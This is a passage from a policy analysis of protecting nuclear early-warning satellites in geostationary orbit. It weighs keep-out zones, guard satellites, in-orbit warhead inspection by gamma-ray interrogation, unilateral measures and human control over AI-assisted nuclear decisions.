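The zones would also give operators more time to respond. A satellite drifting along GEO by one degree a day takes about 23 hours to cover 700 km. In October 2017 Russia's Luch satellite drifted at a similar speed, about 0.9 degrees a day, towards Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military communications satellite. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden estimate that the move required about 5 metres per second of delta-v. Luch stayed nearby for more than two months and came within 12.5 km. The three-country agreement would not have protected Athena-Fidus, because neither France nor Italy would be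 a member.

An attacker willing to use more fuel could arrive much sooner. The times below assume a steady approach in a straight line.

| Approach speed | From 700 km | From 250 km | From 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m/s (one degree a day) | 23 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 32 m/s | 6 hours | 2 hours 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 100 m/s | 1 hour 57 minutes | 42 minutes | 8 minutes |

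Crossing a zone in six hours takes about as much fuel as a communications satellite uses in a year to hold its position. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi estimate that crossing in two to three hours and stopping at the target takes about 200 metres per second of delta-v, or roughly four years' worth of position-holding. A spacecraft meant only to ram its target would need about half as much delta-v to cross in that time, because it would not have to stop.

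The owner gets this warning only if someone notices the intruder. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi suggest checking the area around each satellite every two or three hours, but a spacecraft moving at 100 metres per second could cross the zone between checks. Hourly checks would give the owner at least 57 minutes' warning. A burn of 5 metres per second at the start of that time would move the satellite about 17 km from where the attacker had expected it. The attacker could correct its course, but would need fuel and good sensors.

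The United States can probably track satellites well enough to verify the agreement over most of GEO. Russia's and China's abilities are less clear. Ground telescopes are cheap but cannot see through cloud, and ordinary ones do not work in daylight. Infrared telescopes can follow satellites in GEO by day, and sensors in orbit can watch more often but cost much more.

### Objections to the zones

Robin Dickey and James Wilson of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation, think a sphere is the wrong shape for a safety zone around a satellite. They point out in *Why There Should Not Be a Norm for “Minimum Safe Distance” Between Satellites* (2023) that a spacecraft, unlike a ship, cannot approach freely from any direction. Two satellites in exactly the same orbit stay the same distance apart, while one in a slightly higher or lower orbit drifts past. Distance alone is therefore a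 poor guide to the danger, which depends on where a spacecraft's orbit will take it.

They also argue that large zones would waste space. Satellites in GEO occupy slots about 75 km wide, so a zone with a radius of 700 km would span nearly 19 of them. This would be a serious problem if the zones applied to everyone, but the proposal exempts commercial satellites and those of other countries. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi calculated that only seven satellites would have had to move in January 2021.

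The objection about retired satellites is harder to answer. Operators usually move these satellites to a graveyard orbit 300 to 500 km above GEO, which is inside the proposed zones. A dead satellite 300 km above GEO drifts all the way around the belt about every three months and would pass through every zone. The agreement would need a standing exemption for retired satellites, and the parties would have to watch for a weapon disguised as one.

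Brian Weeden, then at the Secure World Foundation, raised a different objection in a debate with the space analyst Brian Chow. In Chow and Weeden (2020), *Transcript of a Discussion between Dr. Brian Chow and Dr. Brian Weeden*, he says that 50, 100 and 500 km are effectively the same in GEO because a small burn can cover any of them. He is right about fuel, but after the same small burn, a satellite 500 km away takes ten times as long to arrive as one 50 km away, and the defender needs that time.

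The zones would mainly prevent misunderstandings and make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in peacetime. No zone can stop an attack, and jamming and hacking do not require a close approach. A laser might also work from 250 km, the distance at which the proposal allows a declared passage.

The political obstacles to an agreement may be greater than the physical ones. Russia and China probably want to be able to threaten American satellites, and the United States may want the same ability against theirs. All three would have to give up close inspection of one another's satellites in high orbits, including the approaches that American GSSAP satellites have made to China's TJS series. If China wanted zones around its warning satellites, it would also have to list them confidentially, although it officially calls them communications satellites. But Russia and China are coming to depend more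 on their own warning satellites, so they may find an agreement more attractive than they did in 2021.

### Shared movement data and guards

Dickey and Wilson would prefer operators to share data and talk to each other. Operators already move their satellites when the estimated chance of a collision gets too high, but they use different data, software and thresholds. Agreeing on all three would prevent some false alarms. Dickey and Wilson note that when American and Soviet officers negotiated rules to prevent incidents at sea, the Americans rejected a minimum distance and concentrated on dangerous behaviour instead.

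Governments could also record how each satellite in GEO normally behaves, including how far it drifts before correcting its position, and how often and how fast it moves to a new one. Johnson, Roberts and Weeden call this its pattern of life. Machine learning can already detect departures from such a pattern, and a shared record would help governments agree on what counts as unusual. Luch's behavior would still have been hard to judge, because it routinely moved from one satellite to another.

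Sharing data means giving up some secrecy, and the data are worst when the danger is greatest. Two satellites in GEO can look like a single point through a ground telescope while they are still several kilometres apart. Raju and Wan recommend a hotline between military satellite operators, which would let a government ask about an approach long before the satellites get that close.

A guardian satellite flies near a valuable satellite to protect it. It can watch an approaching craft from close by, which ground telescopes cannot do. It can also position itself so that an inspector satellite would risk a collision by coming any closer. Chow said in the 2020 debate that a guardian could block an intruder or push it out of a keep-out zone without damaging it, and that older satellites such as SBIRS would need this protection for at least ten years. Weeden thought guardians could gather information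 and perhaps carry countermeasures, but that spreading the valuable satellites' work over more satellites would be better.

Later simulations by Eddy and colleagues support guards more strongly, provided the guard plans ahead and knows exactly where the attacker is. But a guard that can stop an attacker can probably also attack a satellite, and other governments cannot know what orders it has. Deploying one secretly next to a warning satellite could frighten an opponent into sending a weapon of its own. A guard that only observes is much less threatening and would still make a keep-out zone easier to enforce.

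### Looking for a warhead in orbit

None of these measures would show whether a satellite carries a nuclear bomb. Western intelligence services fear that a new Russian satellite will carry one. The 1967 treaty has no inspection clause. According to Huber, its negotiators saw no way to inspect satellites in space, and inspections on the ground threatened the secrecy of spy satellites. In the year before the treaty opened for signature, 48 of 121 attempted launches (40 per cent) carried reconnaissance satellites, compared with about 5 per cent today.

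In October 2026, Huber, a physicist at Virginia Tech, proposed a method called active interrogation for inspecting satellites for nuclear warheads. An inspecting spacecraft fires a narrow beam of high-energy gamma rays at the satellite. If the beam hits uranium or plutonium, it splits some of the atoms, which release neutrons that the inspector can detect. Ordinary satellite materials also release some neutrons under the beam, but very few slow ones. In a warhead, the explosive around the nuclear core slows many neutrons down, so detecting slow neutrons helps identify the weapon.

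Distance helps separate the neutron signal from the beam's reflection. At 1 km, gamma rays reflected from the satellite return to the inspector in about 7 millionths of a second, while a typical fission neutron takes about 50 millionths. The detector can switch off during the reflection and then start counting neutrons.

In Huber's simulations, an inspector flying alongside a satellite could detect a warhead from up to 1.8 km away after firing its beam for about six minutes. It would find 90 per cent of warheads and raise a false alarm in one inspection in 1,000. A second inspection from about half a kilometre could resolve most doubtful results. Inspectors that fly past would have only 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to fire, and would need stronger beams and larger detectors to work at 0.7 to 2.9 km. The beam would expose the satellite to at most about 1 per cent of the radiation it receives naturally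 over five years.

Huber estimates that 69 inspectors flying alongside their targets could check all 7,852 Starlink satellites in the study within five years. Checking a random tenth would take about 17. If an inspection finds a warhead with probability κ, inspectors check a fraction f of the satellites, and D of them carry warheads, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − κf)ᴰ

With κ at 0.9 and f at 0.1, a state that hid five warheads would have a little over a 37 per cent chance of being caught, which Huber argues might be enough to deter it. But a single warhead would have only a 9 per cent chance of being found, and one bomb could disable much of a large constellation. Random checks would therefore work best alongside targeted inspections of satellites that already look suspicious.

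The inspector does not exist yet. It would use an electron beam to produce gamma rays. Laboratories have demonstrated most of the beam's required capabilities separately, but nobody has built a laser for space that is powerful enough and fires quickly enough. Some orbits are also very expensive to inspect, so Huber suggests checking the satellites there in other ways, such as on the ground before launch.

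The inspected country would also have to cooperate, because a satellite can move away. Huber thinks the parties would need to agree on annual quotas, periods in which a satellite must hold its orbit, radiation limits and rules for breaking off an approach. They would have to let a spacecraft that closely resembles a co-orbital weapon come within about a kilometre of their satellites, and would probably want to inspect that spacecraft before its launch. Russia is unlikely to allow this for a satellite it denies having. If it launches the weapon soon, governments will have to rely on intelligence and telescope observations.

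### What a state can do alone

More ground radars would let a government check for a missile attack after losing its satellites. The United States, for example, could restore its radar coverage to the south. But radars are vulnerable to conventional attack, and a rival may worry that a new one will guide missile defences. That worry led the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict the placement of large radars in their 1972 missile-defence treaty.

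Separating nuclear and conventional missions would give an enemy fewer reasons to attack satellites that serve nuclear forces during a conventional war. This is practical for communications, because separate satellites can carry orders for nuclear and conventional forces. It is much harder for early warning, because the same sensors detect nuclear and conventional missiles. A government is unlikely to withhold data that could help to protect its troops, and if it promised to do so, its enemy could not verify that it had kept the promise.

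The United States could use the new satellites in LEO for regional missile defence and keep those in GEO mainly for nuclear warning, which would partly separate the two roles. An enemy might then leave the GEO satellites alone, but only if it knew about the division and believed it. General Chance Saltzman, the chief of the US Space Force, has suggested a different approach, which is to spread nuclear command and control over 400 satellites to make it harder to destroy (Hays and Mineiro, 2024, *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*). But that would give all 400 a nuclear role, so an attack on any of them could look like the start of a nuclear war.

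A government can review its war plans for attacks that might frighten an enemy into using nuclear weapons. Before an attack on a warning satellite, someone outside the operation should have to assess what the enemy would see and what it would probably do next, and the president should have to approve the attack personally. These steps cost almost nothing and need no agreement with other countries, but they depend on officials taking the reviewers seriously during a war, when there is pressure to act quickly.

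Declared policy is also easy to change. In Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits*, Acton and MacDonald urged the Biden administration to drop the 2018 threat to answer attacks on nuclear command systems with nuclear weapons. The Biden administration softened the wording, but the second Trump administration has endorsed the older policy, so the United States seems to be moving the other way. Washington could instead threaten a severe conventional response, which an enemy might believe more readily. It could also promise not to strike first at Russian or Chinese warning satellites. Russia and China might not believe the promise, but it would give American commanders a clear rule.

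### Keeping people in control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding, and neither country can check what software the other uses. It also covers only the final decision, which a president could make personally on the basis of a false alarm from an AI program.

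A successor agreement that protected warning satellites would have to cover earlier steps, such as confirming an attack. Each government could promise not to treat an AI program's report as confirmation until a person had compared the raw satellite and radar data. Others could not verify this, but each government would have good reason to keep the promise, since a false alarm would endanger its own country first. Raju and Wan suggest starting from the view, which China, Russia and the United States already share, that nobody should fully automate nuclear decisions.

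Wider talks on autonomous weapons have gone badly. In November 2026, Russia was holding up a UN effort to regulate such weapons, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The negotiators eventually agreed to work on a text that may not be binding, according to BriefTea's summary of a Guardian report. More than 100 countries had wanted a binding law, but the United States, Britain, France and Germany also resisted one.

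A narrow rule on autonomous approaches to warning satellites might be easier to agree on. Commercial servicing craft already do much of their approach automatically but stop at set points until a human operator tells them to continue. States could require the same kind of stops near any declared warning satellite, for instance at 250 km and again at 50 km, and forbid software from starting an approach without a human order.

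Outside observers can verify where a spacecraft stops, but not whether a human operator or a neural network decided that it should continue, because either can send it along exactly the same path. Inspecting the software before launch would not solve this problem, since controllers can replace the software by radio afterwards. Militaries are also unlikely to hand over their guidance code.

An agreement should limit what a spacecraft does near a warning satellite, whether or not AI is steering it. If the parties capped the approach speed at 1 metre per second within 50 km of the satellite, a spacecraft would need almost 14 hours to cover that distance. Trackers could detect a violation without knowing anything about the software, and both sides would have time to talk before the spacecraft arrived. At close range, trackers would need sensors in orbit, perhaps on an unarmed guard satellite,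 because a telescope on the ground might show the two spacecraft as a single point of light.
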